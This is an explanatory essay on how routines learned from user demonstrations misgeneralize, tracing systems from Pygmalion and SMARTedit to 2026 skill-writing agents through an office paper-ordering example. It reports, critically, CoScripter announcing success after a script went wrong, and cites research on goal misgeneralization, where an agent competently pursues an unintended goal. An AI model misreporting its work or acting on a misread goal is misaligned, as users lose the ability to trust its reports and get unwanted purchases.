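# How demonstrated routines misgeneralize when an agent replays them in changed conditions

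## Teaching a routine by showing it

In programming by demonstration, a user automates a task by performing it as usual, once or a few times, while software records each click and keystroke. From this record, the software builds a procedure that it can run later on its own. The aim, as Allen Cypher explains in the introduction to *Watch What I Do* (1993), is to let anyone who knows how to do a job on a computer automate it without learning a programming language. He dates the first such system, David C. Smith's Pygmalion, to 1975. In the newest versions, the software is a computer agent, a program that uses a language model to read the screen and decide what to click or type next.

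The crudest tool is the macro recorder, which plays back recorded keystrokes and clicks. Henry Lieberman, in his *Introduction* to the 2001 collection *Your Wish Is My Command*, calls such macros brittle because a small change in their surroundings can stop them working. Researchers wanted a procedure that would also work in situations similar but not identical to the demonstrated one. Lieberman calls this generalization the central problem of the field. It is hard because a demonstration shows what the user did but mostly leaves out why. Cypher writes that users are "quietly and imperceptibly making decisions". They search the screen by eye, read it, and interpret it in the light of their goals, but a log of clicks records very little of this.

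### One order of paper

An office manager orders printer paper every month and wants a computer agent to take over the task, so she asks it to watch her place an order. She opens a supplier's website, types "A4 paper" into the search box and clicks the first result, a box of Norden paper at $24. It is also the cheapest A4 paper on the page. She adds it to the cart and places the order.

Her run through the task is a *demonstration*, and the stored log of it is a *recording*. *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?* (Hammoudi, 2016) describes the recordings made by web-testing tools. These tools capture clicks, keystrokes and navigation, and later replay them in the browser. Each step has up to three parts: an action, a locator and a value. The locator is an expression that identifies one element on the page, for example by its name, its text or its position in the page's structure.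 An agent's recording has a similar core, but may also include screenshots and the user's spoken comments. In this form, the manager's order takes six lines.

| Line | Action | Locator | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | supplier's home page | |
| 2 | type | search box | A4 paper |
| 3 | click | "Search" button | |
| 4 | click | first item in the list of results | |
| 5 | click | "Add to cart" button | |
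| 6 | click | "Place order" button | |

Line 4 is a guess, because the item she clicked was the first result, the Norden box and the cheapest A4 paper. The software could have written any of those in the locator column and the log would have been just as accurate. In *Characterizing PBD Systems*, a chapter of the same 1993 book, Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby use the term "data description" for the rule that determines which object a procedure selects when it runs in a new context. To write one, the software has to work out why the user picked this object and not another, so it needs her *intent*, meaning what she wanted the demonstration to achieve, including the conditions under which she wanted it.

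A *routine* is the reusable procedure that the agent derives from one or more recordings. Its *parameters* are the parts that should differ from run to run, such as a date or a quantity. Quantity is an obvious candidate here, but it doesn't appear in the six lines because the site's default of one box suited the manager and she never touched the field. Cypher and colleagues treat this as a standard trap. A good demonstration shows all the work, but users skip a step whenever their example happens to be in the right state already. In their case, someone who wants text both bold and italic demonstrates on text that is already bold. The manager may also have skipped a step with price. She didn't sort the results by price, and the log would be the same whether price doesn't matter to her or she saw that the cheapest box was already at the top.

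*Replay* is any later run of the routine. It depends on *binding*, which means finding the element on the current screen that each recorded step refers to. *PreAct* (2026) describes a system that does this almost mechanically. The agent solves the task once and compiles that run into a small program. The program then runs without calling the language model at each step, and the full agent takes over again only when a check fails. This made replays 8.5 to 13 times faster. Alternatively, the agent can treat the routine as guidance and plan afresh each time. The system in *Work2Skill* (2026) converts recordings into a *skill*, a set of written instructions that an agent reads before acting. The agent has no access to the recording, so the wording of the skill matters a good deal. If an instruction is "click the first result", the agent cannot know that the first result was also the cheapest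 when the routine was recorded.

### What changes between runs

The replays go well at first. Then the supplier sells the top slot in its search results to an advertiser, and the Norden box drops to second place. Some months later, Norden costs $58 and a store brand costs $22. Finally, the office stops printing. Here is what three routines that fit the recording perfectly would order at each point, assuming the advertised product is never the cheapest A4 paper.

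| Situation | "Click the first result" | "Buy Norden A4" | "Buy the cheapest A4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the demonstration | Norden, $24 | Norden, $24 | Norden, $24 |
| Advertisement in the first slot | advertised product | Norden, $24 | Norden, $24 |
| Norden at $58, store brand at $22 | advertised product | Norden, $58 | store brand, $22 |
| Office no longer prints | advertised product | Norden, $58 | store brand, $22 |

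The advertisement changes only the *layout*. The paper she wanted is still for sale on the same terms, but in a different place on the page. *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* (Kluge and Stocco, 2025) gives a real case from the homepage of the video-call service Zoom, which went through a large redesign between September 2022 and January 2023. One locator, based on an element's position in the top bar, returned a button for calling a phone number on the old page and the "Support" button on the new one. Someone who compared the two pages could, at least in principle, spot this without knowing what the user wanted.

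Prices are *values*, and they can change without affecting the layout. When Norden's price goes from $24 to $58, every button stays where it was and every locator still works. The agent can read the new price on the screen, but whether it matters depends on what the manager cared about, which the recording doesn't show. Cypher gives an example from spreadsheets. A macro selects cells A1 through A15, but the user wanted this month's sales by employee, so the macro misses a row as soon as somebody joins the department.

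(Is a jump from $24 to $58 realistic? Probably. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), in *Turning Public Money into Amazon's Profits* (2025), went through the purchasing records of 128 American cities, counties and school districts. On one day in May 2023 Amazon charged the city of Boulder $8.99 for a pack of twelve markers and charged Denver's public schools $28.63 for the identical pack. Across the 100 products that these bodies ordered most often, the highest price was on average 136% above the lowest; the Norden box rises by 142%. The marker prices come from two different buyers, so they don't tell us how often a single office would see such a jump, only that one seller's prices for the same goods can lie this far apart.)

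When the office stops printing, the manager no longer has a reason to buy paper, but an agent could read everything on the supplier's site and find no grounds for stopping. All three columns of the table are then wrong, including "buy the cheapest A4", which had seemed the sensible reading until then. Lieberman remarks that much of the work on programming by example concerns how to do something, and that when to do it is equally important. The manager's routine depended on the office using paper, as it did when she gave the demonstration, and it's hard to imagine her thinking to mention that.

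### Stopping, and carrying on wrongly

Suppose the supplier renames the "Add to cart" button. A routine that looks for the old name finds nothing, the run halts with an error, and no paper arrives. This is *breakage*, in which a replay stops or visibly fails because the agent can no longer carry out a step. Software testers have studied it at length, since their recorded tests break when the site changes. Hammoudi ran such tests against 453 versions of eight web applications and logged 1,065 breakages. Fragile locators caused 73.6% of them, according to *ReproBreak* (2026), a dataset of similar cases. Breakages waste time, but someone can usually see that one has happened.

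*Misgeneralization* is when a replay runs competently but does something the user did not intend. With Norden at $58, the search, click and payment all work, and the supplier sends its usual confirmation. The price rise was a *silent change*, one that produces no error when the agent repeats the old action. Layout changes can be silent too. In Cypher's introduction, a user records a macro that backs up a document named "May Advertisement" by dragging an icon from one screen position to another. The icons have moved by the time of the replay, so the same drag puts a document named "Phone Numbers" into a folder named "Price List" without producing an error.

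Machine-learning researchers make a similar distinction for agents that learn by training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates capability misgeneralization, where an agent acts incompetently in conditions unlike its training, from goal misgeneralization, where it competently advances a goal that nobody intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because the agent can use its abilities to reach very bad outcomes. A routine for buying paper is much simpler than a trained agent, so the analogy is limited, but it seems to hold in one respect. Greater skill reduces breakage but does nothing by itself to reduce misgeneralization. An agent that can find a renamed button will reach the checkout more often, but still with whichever box its routine names. *The Alignment Problem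 from a Deep Learning Perspective* similarly says that when a planning agent has the wrong goal, a better model of the world can make the outcome worse.

Misgeneralization is also harder to notice, because the software reports the same things it would after a success. In *Visual Web Test Repair*, Stocco, Yandrapally and Mesbah (2018) describe this problem in software testing as "silent" breakages, in which a test neither stops nor fails but departs from its purpose, so only a person checking its actions by hand can catch it. They examined 733 locator breakages in four web applications. The locator found nothing in 695 cases and selected the wrong element in 38, and they observed no silent breakages.

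That result probably offers little reassurance about the office manager's case. The 38 wrong selections were noticed because the test stopped, either at the faulty step or at a later one that could not run. In the shop, every product page has the same "Add to cart" button, so lines 5 and 6 of the recording still run after a wrong choice at line 4. Studies of this kind also follow changes between versions of the software, while the tester largely controls the contents. Hammoudi filled the databases behind her applications herself, so no supplier could raise a price partway through. The office may also stop needing paper, while a tester still has reason to run the test.

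A routine is also meant to run without the user there to check the result, as a tester would. *Syll* (2026) presents a system in which a stored demonstration can run on a schedule. Its design includes a confirmation step for purchases, which would give the manager one chance to see the $58 price. Without a step like that, she would learn the price only if she read the invoice, and she would find out about the unwanted paper from the boxes piling up beside an unused printer.

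### Recording features in 2026

Until recently, this problem concerned few people outside research and software testing. OpenAI released a feature named Record & Replay in its Codex app on 18 June 2026 (Vaughan, 2026, *Record and Replay*), and Anthropic was rolling out a similar one for Claude Cowork by 21 July (Sood, 2026, *Forget prompts*). Both features turn one recorded performance into a skill, and both companies ask users to add information that the screen doesn't show. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* page advises users to state their goal and the inputs that might vary before they start, and to write in any hidden preferences afterwards. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* recommends talking while recording, for instance to explain how to choose between two options. This is good advice, but it only helps with the reasons that the user thinks of at the time.

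The manager has shown an agent how to buy paper and gone back to her other work. What does the agent infer from those six lines about what she wants? If the page, the prices or the office has changed, how could it know that the inference no longer holds?

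## How early systems generalized a recording

To repeat line 4 of the manager's order, the software needs a rule for selecting a box of paper on a page it hasn't processed before. Some early researchers asked the user to state such rules. Others had the software infer them from examples. This is less work for the user, but a wrongly inferred rule can give right answers for a long time before anyone notices the error.

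### Letting the user state the rule

Pygmalion, a 1975 system, inferred nothing; users showed which values were parameters by how they entered them. Smith, who wrote the system, explains in a later commentary (*Pygmalion*) how to teach it the factorial function, which for 6 is 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, by working out one case on the screen. He types 6 into an icon, and from then on the system records what he does. To subtract 1 from 6, he drags the 6 out of the icon into the left side of a subtraction and types a 1 into the right side. Because he dragged the 6 and typed the 1, later runs subtract 1 from whatever number the icon holds.

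The calculation also has to stop when the number reaches 1. Smith adds a test for this at the start, although his example number is 6. As a programmer, he knows the procedure will be used on other numbers, and he admits that relying on this knowledge fits poorly with the hope of opening programming to more people. If the procedure has no instructions for 1, Pygmalion stops when it reaches that number, prompts the user for instructions, and adds them to the procedure. Tinker, a slightly later system by Henry Lieberman, doesn't require users to plan for such cases in advance. When it reaches a case it can't handle, it prompts them for a condition that distinguishes the new case from the old ones.

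Macro recorders use no rule to generalize a recording. This works well enough in a text editor, where the macro consists of editing commands. Myers explains in *Demonstrational Interfaces* that Apple's MacroMaker instead stored raw events, such as the mouse button going down at position (23,456), and might not record which icon was there.

Daniel Halbert developed SmallStar between 1980 and 1984 to address the problem that a recording leaves out the user's reason for choosing particular objects. The system simulated part of the Xerox Star, an early office computer that showed documents and folders as icons. In *SmallStar*, Halbert gives the example of a list of three files: A.BAS, LETTER.TXT and A1.BAS. On a system with typed commands, a user might enter "delete *.BAS", which states the pattern. With a mouse, she selects A.BAS and A1.BAS and deletes them without stating a pattern. She may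 have meant every file ending in .BAS, every such file beginning with A, or every file beginning with A. More examples may not show which she meant. If she deletes A.BAS in one demonstration and A1.BAS in another, all three patterns still fit.

So Halbert gave up on inference. SmallStar attaches a data description to every object in a recording, always starting from the same default, which the user can correct. For icons the default is the name. If the user moved a document named "Treaty" out of a folder while recording, the program will look for "Treaty" again unless she opens a form and changes the rule. She can choose the first or last document in the folder, have the program ask her each time, or accept any document. She can also limit the match by when the contents last changed, which helps if several versions share a name. An earlier version of SmallStar asked for the rule during recording,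 but this proved distracting. Five people tried the system informally and usually managed to record a task, sometimes with a little coaching.

In the paper order, SmallStar's default would be "Norden A4", and the form would also offer "the first result" but not "the cheapest A4". Halbert concedes that his list of options is incomplete and that adding new kinds of description might require a programming language, which would defeat much of the purpose. The form only helps people who open it, and the manager has little reason to question the default before the price reaches $58, because it works on the day of the recording.

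### Showing the next click

Allen Cypher's Eager (1991) inferred the rule itself and then showed the user the action it predicted next. It ran in HyperCard, a Macintosh program for building small applications, and looked for repetition in the background. According to Cypher and colleagues, Eager first checked that two commands had the same verb, such as "Cut Button". It then compared the commands' objects using properties that a developer had listed as suitable for patterns. For a button, these were its name, number and ID. If the user cut a button named A and later one named B, Eager could match the commands because the names fit the sequence A, B, C. For numbers, it could recognize equal values, steps of one and other linear patterns.

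After two or three repetitions, Eager highlights in color where it predicts the user will click next, or displays the text it predicts she will type. Her next action either confirms the inference or gives Eager a new example to learn from. She can spot a mistake before it has any effect, without reading a program or answering questions.

However, the highlight shows which item Eager chose, but not why. Suppose Eager had worked on the supplier's website and watched the manager order paper twice. It would highlight the Norden box, and she would agree whether its rule was "first result", "Norden" or "cheapest". She could catch a wrong rule only if she was looking at the screen when that rule picked the wrong item.

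Paynter and Witten, in *Domain-Independent Programming by Demonstration in Existing Applications*, object that Eager doesn't explain its predictions, so users have to trust it, which they do reluctantly. They added explanations to their own system, Familiar. In one of their examples, a user sorts files into one folder for word-processor documents and another for spreadsheets. After three files, Familiar's prediction includes creating the spreadsheet folder again. The user rejects this, and Familiar files the next spreadsheet correctly, but then it proposes putting a word-processor document in the spreadsheet folder. According to a help balloon, Familiar has treated the destination as a constant because the last two files went to the same folder. After one more demonstration, Familiar connects the destination with the kind of file, and the user lets it run until the original folder is empty.

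In that example the user could see the mistake without a balloon, since the document was about to go into the wrong folder. An explanation would help more when the prediction is right for the wrong reason, as in the manager's case, but someone who sees the right box highlighted may not ask for one.

### Keeping every rule that fits

While Eager uses a single interpretation, SMARTedit, a text editor from the University of Washington, keeps every interpretation that fits the evidence so far and discards those that new evidence rules out. The remaining set is called a *version space*, an idea from a 1982 paper by the machine-learning researcher Tom Mitchell.

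Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001), in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, treat each step of a demonstration as a pair (i, o), where i is the state of the editor before the step and o is the state after it. The state consists of the text, the cursor position, the clipboard and the current selection. A candidate program h turns one state into another, and it is consistent with the example if h(i) = o. If H is the set of all candidates and D is the set of examples, the version space is

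V = {h in H : h(i) = o for every (i, o) in D}.

To act in a new state i, SMARTedit runs every program in V on i and collects the results, {h(i) : h in V}. Programs that represent different reasons for the user's action may still produce the same result.

Lau and her coauthors illustrate this with a user who wants to delete all the comments from the source of a web page. She moves the cursor to the start of the first comment and deletes the comment. Her cursor movement fits many programs, including these:

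- move to row 4, column 21
- move forward 42 characters
- move to just after "sample", the word that happens to precede the comment
- move to just after "ample"
- move to just before the four characters that open a comment

At the second comment these programs send the cursor to different places, so SMARTedit takes a weighted vote among them. Its designers chose the weights in advance, assuming that people most often search for strings of five characters, so the first guess is to move to just after "ample", with a probability of 36%. The user presses "Try another guess" and gets the correct position, which has a probability of 26%. Her choice becomes a second example, which eliminates the programs based on "sample", "ample" and the fixed row and column. At the third comment SMARTedit makes the right move, with a probability of 93%.

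The number of possible programs grows quickly with the number of steps: two steps with 100 candidates each make 10,000 programs. If the choice at one step doesn't restrict the choice at the other, SMARTedit can store the two lists of 100 separately and combine them only when needed. The "algebra" in the paper's title is a set of operations for building large version spaces out of small ones in this way.

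A larger H can express more of what users might want, but it takes more examples to narrow down. Lau and colleagues cite a standard bound from learning theory, which puts the number of examples required at

m > (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)),

where ε is the error rate one will tolerate on later inputs and δ is the chance of ending up with a worse program than that. For 1,000 candidates, a 10% error rate and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 100 examples. Few users would give a tenth of that. The bound is a worst case, and it assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the examples, an assumption that fails when a supplier redesigns its site or changes its prices.

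In 18 of 30 editing tasks, SMARTedit needed only one or two worked examples to do the rest correctly. One of the researchers gave those demonstrations, so they were probably cleaner than an ordinary user's would be. The outlier was a task that converted an array of numbers to another format. After two examples, SMARTedit handled the third through the eighteenth cases without error. At the nineteenth, the data crossed a row boundary for the first time. Two programs that had agreed up to then gave different results, and the wrong one had the higher weight. If the nineteenth case had come earlier, three examples would have been enough. The sixteen successes in between gave no evidence about which program was right, because both would have produced them.

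Lau, Wolfman and colleagues explain in *Learning Repetitive Text-editing Procedures with SMARTedit* that the system displays a probability of 100% when all surviving programs give the same result, although it may not have found the correct program yet. This probability applies only to the next action.

SMARTedit also did not learn when to stop. For tasks with a loop inside a loop, the user had to indicate when the inner loop was finished, or it would have run forever. Six computer science students tried seven tasks. The last task needed a nested loop, and only one student solved it in the intended way. Those who failed had assumed that the software would work out by itself when the inner loop should end.

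### The paper order as a version space

The same procedure works for line 4 of the recording, with the results page as the input and the chosen item as the output. Suppose H contains five rules, and the manager demonstrates the order a second time, in the month when an advertisement has pushed the $24 Norden box into second place, and clicks the Norden box again.

| Rule | First demonstration | Second demonstration | Choice with Norden at $58 |
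|---|---|---|---|
| First result | fits | contradicted | |
| Second result | contradicted | | |
| Most expensive A4 | contradicted | | |
| Norden A4 | fits | fits | Norden, $58 |
| Cheapest A4 | fits | fits | store brand, $22 |

The second demonstration eliminated rules only because the page had changed. The two remaining rules choose the same product until Norden's price rises above the store brand's. They then choose different products, and the software can use that disagreement alone as a signal to ask her which one she wants. If she picks the store brand, only "cheapest A4" is left.

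This result depends on which rules H contained. Suppose H had also contained "Norden, unless it costs more than $40, and otherwise the cheapest". This rule fits all three of her choices, and would differ from "cheapest A4" only in a month when Norden cost, say, $26 and the store brand $22. Narrowing the version space to one rule eliminates the others in H, but the remaining rule could still be wrong.

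Voting, too, depends on which rules are in H. If an advertisement takes the top slot after the first demonstration, "Norden" and "cheapest" outvote "first result" by two to one, and the software buys the right paper. But if H also contains "the item nearest the search box" and "the item highest on the page", and both fit the first demonstration, the advertised product wins by three to two. The result changes because the designer has described position in more ways, even though the manager still wants the same paper. Weights can correct for this, but then the designer has to decide how plausible each rule is.

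A version space can also become empty. If the manager once buys a recycled paper that is neither first, nor Norden, nor the cheapest, no rule in the table fits her purchase. The software then has nothing to propose, which is inconvenient, but the manager can see that it has failed.

When the office stops printing, the method gives no warning. Every rule in H selects some box of paper, so the rules can all select the same box even though nobody wants the order. To do better, H would need a rule such as "buy nothing if the office no longer prints", and the input would have to include whether the office still prints. Agreement among the surviving rules is therefore weak evidence that the order is still wanted, although disagreement among them is a useful signal.

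### Ranking the rules that remain

Flash Fill, which Microsoft added to Excel 2013, brought a similar method to a great many people. Sumit Gulwani had published the algorithm in 2011, in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*. The user types the result she wants for one row, such as "Ada" next to "Ada Lovelace". The software then constructs every program in its small language that turns "Ada Lovelace" into "Ada", and represents them in a compact form much like SMARTedit's. These programs include "copy the first word", "copy the first three characters" and "write Ada". The software ranks them and uses the highest-ranked one to fill the column.

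The ranking favors simple programs, such as those with fewer conditions and fewer pieces of text to join. A usable ranking also has to favor programs that take their output from the input, because otherwise it could choose "write Ada", a very simple program that would put Ada in every row. Gulwani's algorithm can point the user to rows where the remaining programs produce different outputs, so that she knows where to look.

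Spreadsheets are an easy case in one respect, because all the rows already exist when the software generalizes. It can compare its candidate programs on the actual data, and the user can look down the column and undo the result. The manager's future results pages, by contrast, don't exist yet. A preference for simple rules might also mislead the software in the manager's case, because "first result" is simpler than "cheapest A4", which requires finding and comparing prices.

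### Why these systems did not catch on

Before Flash Fill, programming by demonstration (PBD) had produced many papers and hardly any widely used products. In *Why PBD Systems Fail* (2008), Tessa Lau, the lead author of the SMARTedit work, blames this mainly on poor usability, drawing on three systems she helped build. Her team later rebuilt SMARTedit inside a word processor but never released that version. Sheepdog learned to repair network settings on Windows computers by watching experts do it. CoScripter recorded tasks on websites as lists of steps in plain English, which users could edit and share.

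Her first guideline is that a system should detect its own failures. Her most worrying observation is about CoScripter, whose steps had no formal syntax. The software had to interpret each step on the current page, and it sometimes chose the wrong action. An error midway through a script usually made the remaining steps go wrong too, yet CoScripter then displayed a message that the script had completed successfully. Few users watched closely enough to notice, and those who did were confused. The office manager would encounter misgeneralization in this form on ordinary websites.

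SMARTedit failed more obviously. If a user made a mistake in a demonstration, or wanted something the system couldn't express, the version space became empty and the user had to start again. This made no sense to someone who didn't know how the algorithm worked.

Lau also wants users to be able to correct a system directly. To fix Sheepdog, an expert had to record another demonstration and retrain it. SMARTedit's users wanted to edit its guesses by hand, for example by typing in a font size. They could do this only if they understood the system's descriptions, so Lau advises showing users a model they can follow. SMARTedit's descriptions could be obscure, such as "set the CharWeight to 1" for making text bold. Sheepdog's procedures were even harder to understand, because the only way to find out what one would do was to run it. Its intended users, system administrators, worried that a procedure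 might wipe a client's hard disk, and Lau remarks that 99% accuracy is little comfort if the remaining 1% can be destructive.

Her last two guidelines concern how automation fits into a person's work. The first is that systems should cope with interruptions and let users do part of the job themselves. Early versions of Sheepdog failed if an instant message popped up. The second is that the benefit of automation has to exceed the trouble of using it. SMARTedit began as a separate editor, and people didn't think a quick change was worth switching editors for. Several CoScripter users complained that finding the right script took longer than doing the task by hand.

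Lau's evidence consists of user studies and informal feedback on her own systems, and she gives no figures for how often each problem occurred. Some of the problems she classes as usability problems are also failures of inference. Clearer wording would have helped people notice that CoScripter had gone wrong, but it wouldn't have made CoScripter choose the right action. Still, her explanation fits the later success of Flash Fill fairly well. Flash Fill was built into a program that people already used, required very little from users, and displayed its results where they could check them.

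### How much should the software guess?

Researchers disagreed about whether software should make these guesses at all. At a 1991 conference panel, the interface researcher Ben Shneiderman argued that complex inference takes control away from users and makes a system less predictable. Myers, who had built several systems that made inferences, replied that applications had become too complicated for users to specify everything, so the computer had to fill in the rest. He thought good feedback could deal with the problems Shneiderman raised.

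Myers acknowledged that a system that infers can do the wrong thing even when the user has made no mistake, while one that doesn't infer goes wrong only when the user does. If nobody notices a wrong guess, it becomes part of the procedure. He compared this with spreadsheets, where people keep writing formulas even though they often contain errors. The comparison seems less reassuring for a routine that spends money while its owner is away. Demonstration can also be slower. To show that a click should switch a setting to its opposite, a user has to demonstrate it once from "on" and once from "off", when she could have picked "toggle" from a menu.

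Richard McDaniel worked with Myers on Gamut, a system for building games by demonstration. He favored inference but thought it was a mistake to believe that the computer does the programming. In *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work*, he writes that the user does the difficult conceptual work and the software gives her a more convenient way to record her thoughts. The screen may not show what a behavior depends on. For example, a chess bishop's appearance doesn't suggest that it moves diagonally.

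Gamut therefore lets users give hints along with their examples. They can highlight an object to mark it as relevant, which reduces the number of rules the system has to consider. They can also draw objects that players of the finished game won't see, such as an arrow for a spaceship's speed and direction. With a tool like this, the manager could highlight the price as she clicked the Norden box, and the software would try rules about price first. She would have to create an object to represent the condition that the office still prints, because nothing on the supplier's page shows it.

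A system without inference is harder to use, because the manager has to plan ahead, understand terms such as "data description", and state rules that she normally applies without thinking. With inference, she can teach the task by doing it, but she has less control over what the software learns. Cypher and colleagues thought that this gave inferring systems a reputation for being unreliable, while users of systems without inference could get bogged down in writing programs. Systems that use hints fall somewhere between the two.

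Speech might be the easiest way for users to give a system hints about how to generalize a recording. Lau and colleagues noticed that people find it natural to narrate what they are doing, and suspected that they did much of their teaching this way. They suggested that if a user said "searching", SMARTedit could give more weight to rules about searching for text. At the time, they could only imagine a system that fully understood what the user said. Anthropic assumes this ability when it advises users to talk while recording.

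## How language-model agents turn a recording into a skill

SMARTedit could only choose among rules that its designers had listed. A language model goes through a recording and writes a skill that describes, in ordinary English, the procedure the user seems to be following, so it can use any rule that fits in a sentence, including "Norden, unless it costs more than $40". But the evidence for choosing one rule over another still has to come from the recording or from what the user tells the model.

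### From clicks to actions

A raw recorded click is only a position on the screen. *Work2Skill* describes a recorder that also films the screen and looks up each clicked element in the accessibility tree, a list of on-screen controls that programs provide for screen readers and similar tools. A typical log entry is "Left Click push button - Calendar". For line 5 of the paper order, the tree would supply the name "Add to cart" wherever the button was on the page. Some programs provide few names, so when a click has none, the recorder can take one from an accessibility event within three seconds of the click. It also records where the name came from, since a name taken this way may be wrong.

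Raw events are also too fine-grained to be very useful. *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows a log in which typing "github" takes up a dozen lines, one for each key press and one for each release. Its software merges these into a single action. It also combines a mouse press, a movement and a release into a drag, and drops the stray single click that precedes a double click. For each action, it saves a full screenshot and a close-up with a red X where the user clicked.

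A model that can read images then writes four short entries about the action: what is on the screen, what the user seems to be doing, the action itself and what should happen next. When the user types "github" into the search bar, the model explains that she wants "to find and possibly open the GitHub Desktop application". The model is already guessing at her intent, though only for one step. For line 4 of the paper order, it might write "the user selects the Norden paper" or "the user selects the cheapest paper", and everything after that would build on whichever sentence it wrote.

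### Writing the skill

According to OpenAI's *Record & Replay* page, Codex drafts a skill after a recording. The skill covers when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result. A skill for the manager's order might look like this.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| When to use | The user asks for printer paper, or the monthly order is due. |
| Inputs | Number of boxes. Order one unless the user gives another number. |
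| Steps | Search the supplier's site for "A4 paper". Add the Norden A4 paper to the cart. Place the order. |
| Check | The confirmation page lists Norden A4 paper. |

This is a decent skill. It doesn't depend on the position of a button or a search result, so it would still work despite the advertisement and most redesigns. But the model named the brand in the second step. If the manager wanted the cheapest paper, the agent will buy the wrong box in the month when Norden costs $58, and the check will still pass.

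Both companies give users advice meant to prevent this kind of mistake. OpenAI's examples of hidden preferences are naming conventions, field defaults and decision points. A note about field defaults would cover the quantity box the manager never touched. Anthropic also suggests that users explain why they skip a step. If the manager says "I always take the cheapest" as she clicks, the model can write the second step correctly.

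But anything she says aloud has to be written into the skill, because Anthropic keeps only a set of screenshots, not the video or audio, after Claude has reviewed the recording. She can read the proposed skill before saving it, which is her best chance to notice that her remark about price is missing. If the recording overlaps with a skill she already has, Claude may propose changes to that skill, so she can use another demonstration to correct it.

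*Work2Skill* lets the writing model investigate more freely. The model reads the task description, then the log of actions, then images from the beginning, the critical steps and the end. If a click is unclear, it can pull frames from the video to see what happened next. It can also return to the evidence after writing a draft. A written policy requires it to replace names, dates and other inputs with general descriptions, but keep selection rules, formulas, thresholds and stopping conditions.

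One of the resulting skills, printed in full, comes from a restaurant booking. The user wanted a table for ten at a restaurant named Cotogna. Before confirming, the agent was to look up three other restaurants in the Scranton area, "as a fallback plan in case Cotogna is full", and mark the top two as favorites. In the skill, the restaurant, date and party size are inputs. The instructions cover details that a hurried person would miss, such as checking whether the site has reset the date after a new search. The model also listed the area for the fallback restaurants as an input, but the steps still mention only Scranton. It made a sensible guess that "top" means the site's "Top Rated" order unless the task gives another ranking.

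Nothing in this process confirms that a skill is correct. The model doesn't try the skill while writing it, and the software's final checks cover things like the file's format and whether the model reread the file after the last change.

### How much the skills help

To test the system, people recorded themselves doing 350 tasks, about eight and a half hours of work. Sixty-four tasks came from MyPCBench, a set of office and personal errands, and 286 came from OSWorld-Verified, which covers a wider range of desktop and web programs. The researchers threw out recordings that skipped a key operation or ended in the wrong state. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two smaller Qwen models, 35B and 9B) then attempted the tasks with and without skills they had written themselves.

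On a scale from 0 to 100, mean scores for all four rose with the skills, by 4.7 to 10.5 points on MyPCBench and by 3.1 to 7.5 points on OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.5 fully completed 48% of the MyPCBench tasks, up from 23%.

The quality of the written skills made a large difference. GPT-5.5 gained 10.5 points on MyPCBench from skills it wrote itself but only 1.1 points from skills the 9B Qwen model wrote, although both models had studied the same demonstrations.

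The researchers also withheld parts of the evidence from GPT-5.5 while it wrote the MyPCBench skills. With all the evidence, its skills led to a score of 85.3. Without the still images, the score fell by 10.6 points, to about the same level as with no skill, even though the model could still take frames from the video. The skills written without the images still led to more fully completed tasks than no skill did. Removing either the accessibility-tree names or the keystroke log lowered the score by at least five points, but the keystroke result is hard to interpret because that test also removed the markings on the images. Written descriptions of the actions, with no pictures, worked better than video alone.

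In all of these tests the model also had the written task, and the policy required it to treat that text as the goal and the recording as fallible evidence of how to reach it. So the tests measure which evidence helps a model describe how to do a task, not whether it could infer the task from the recording alone, as an agent would have to if the manager recorded her six lines without comment.

### Old skills, new instructions

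*Work2Skill* also reports results for models using the 64 MyPCBench skills, unchanged, on altered versions of the tasks. A request for a flight to New York on Friday evening with a seat on the left became a request for a flight to Philadelphia on Tuesday morning with a seat on the right. In an app for betting on future events, "the three largest positions" became "the two smallest". One alteration went further, replacing the task of preparing an unfinished tax return with that of looking up details of an old return without changing anything.

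For comparison, the researchers gave the same models text from two earlier systems, ShowUI-Aloha and Demo2Tutorial. Demo2Tutorial, by Bai and colleagues, converts a demonstration into an illustrated software tutorial. The comparison did not include Instruction Agent, a 2025 system that also turned experts' demonstrations into written instructions. The table shows the change in score on the altered tasks, relative to the same model with no skill.

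| Model | *Work2Skill* | ShowUI-Aloha | Demo2Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +8.3 | +2.1 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.9 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +8.6 | −1.8 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +8.5 | +4.2 | +2.9 |

Each of the two older systems made two of the four models worse. On the original tasks, ShowUI-Aloha's text lowered the score in six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, and Demo2Tutorial's text lowered it in two. Several of these drops are under a point and may be noise. The comparison is a little unfair to both systems, because the researchers kept only ShowUI-Aloha's descriptions of actions, without its explanations or expectations, and removed the pictures from Demo2Tutorial's tutorials.

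A correct account of a task may make an agent worse at it by including details that no longer apply. ShowUI-Aloha's descriptions include whatever the demonstrator typed or selected, so an agent looking for a flight to Philadelphia would also see the demonstrator's New York booking. This can't be the whole explanation, because the descriptions were no more helpful on the original tasks, where those details were right. Perhaps a long list of clicks also distracts a model that could have completed the task without it.

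In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that demonstrations helped the agent considerably. They ran 361 tasks from OSWorld on ordinary Windows and Mac computers, and a person first demonstrated a different version of each task. For example, before the agent had to copy all files matching a pattern while preserving the folder structure, the person showed it how to copy a single picture from one folder to another. The agent, which used the older GPT-4o model, completed 217 of the 361 tasks. On a sample of 30 tasks, it completed 63% with demonstrations and 37% without.

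One of their examples suggests that demonstrations help by supplying steps the agent would otherwise miss. The agent had to edit a file and commit the change to a code repository. Without a demonstration, it edited a copy outside the repository, opened the program for committing changes, found nothing to commit and got stuck. The demonstration included copying the file into the repository. A newer model might have worked that out unaided, which would help to explain why the same kind of text did so little for GPT-5.5 and Opus. But the text also did little for the 9B Qwen model on OSWorld-Verified, so the parts of ShowUI-Aloha that the later comparison left out probably mattered too.

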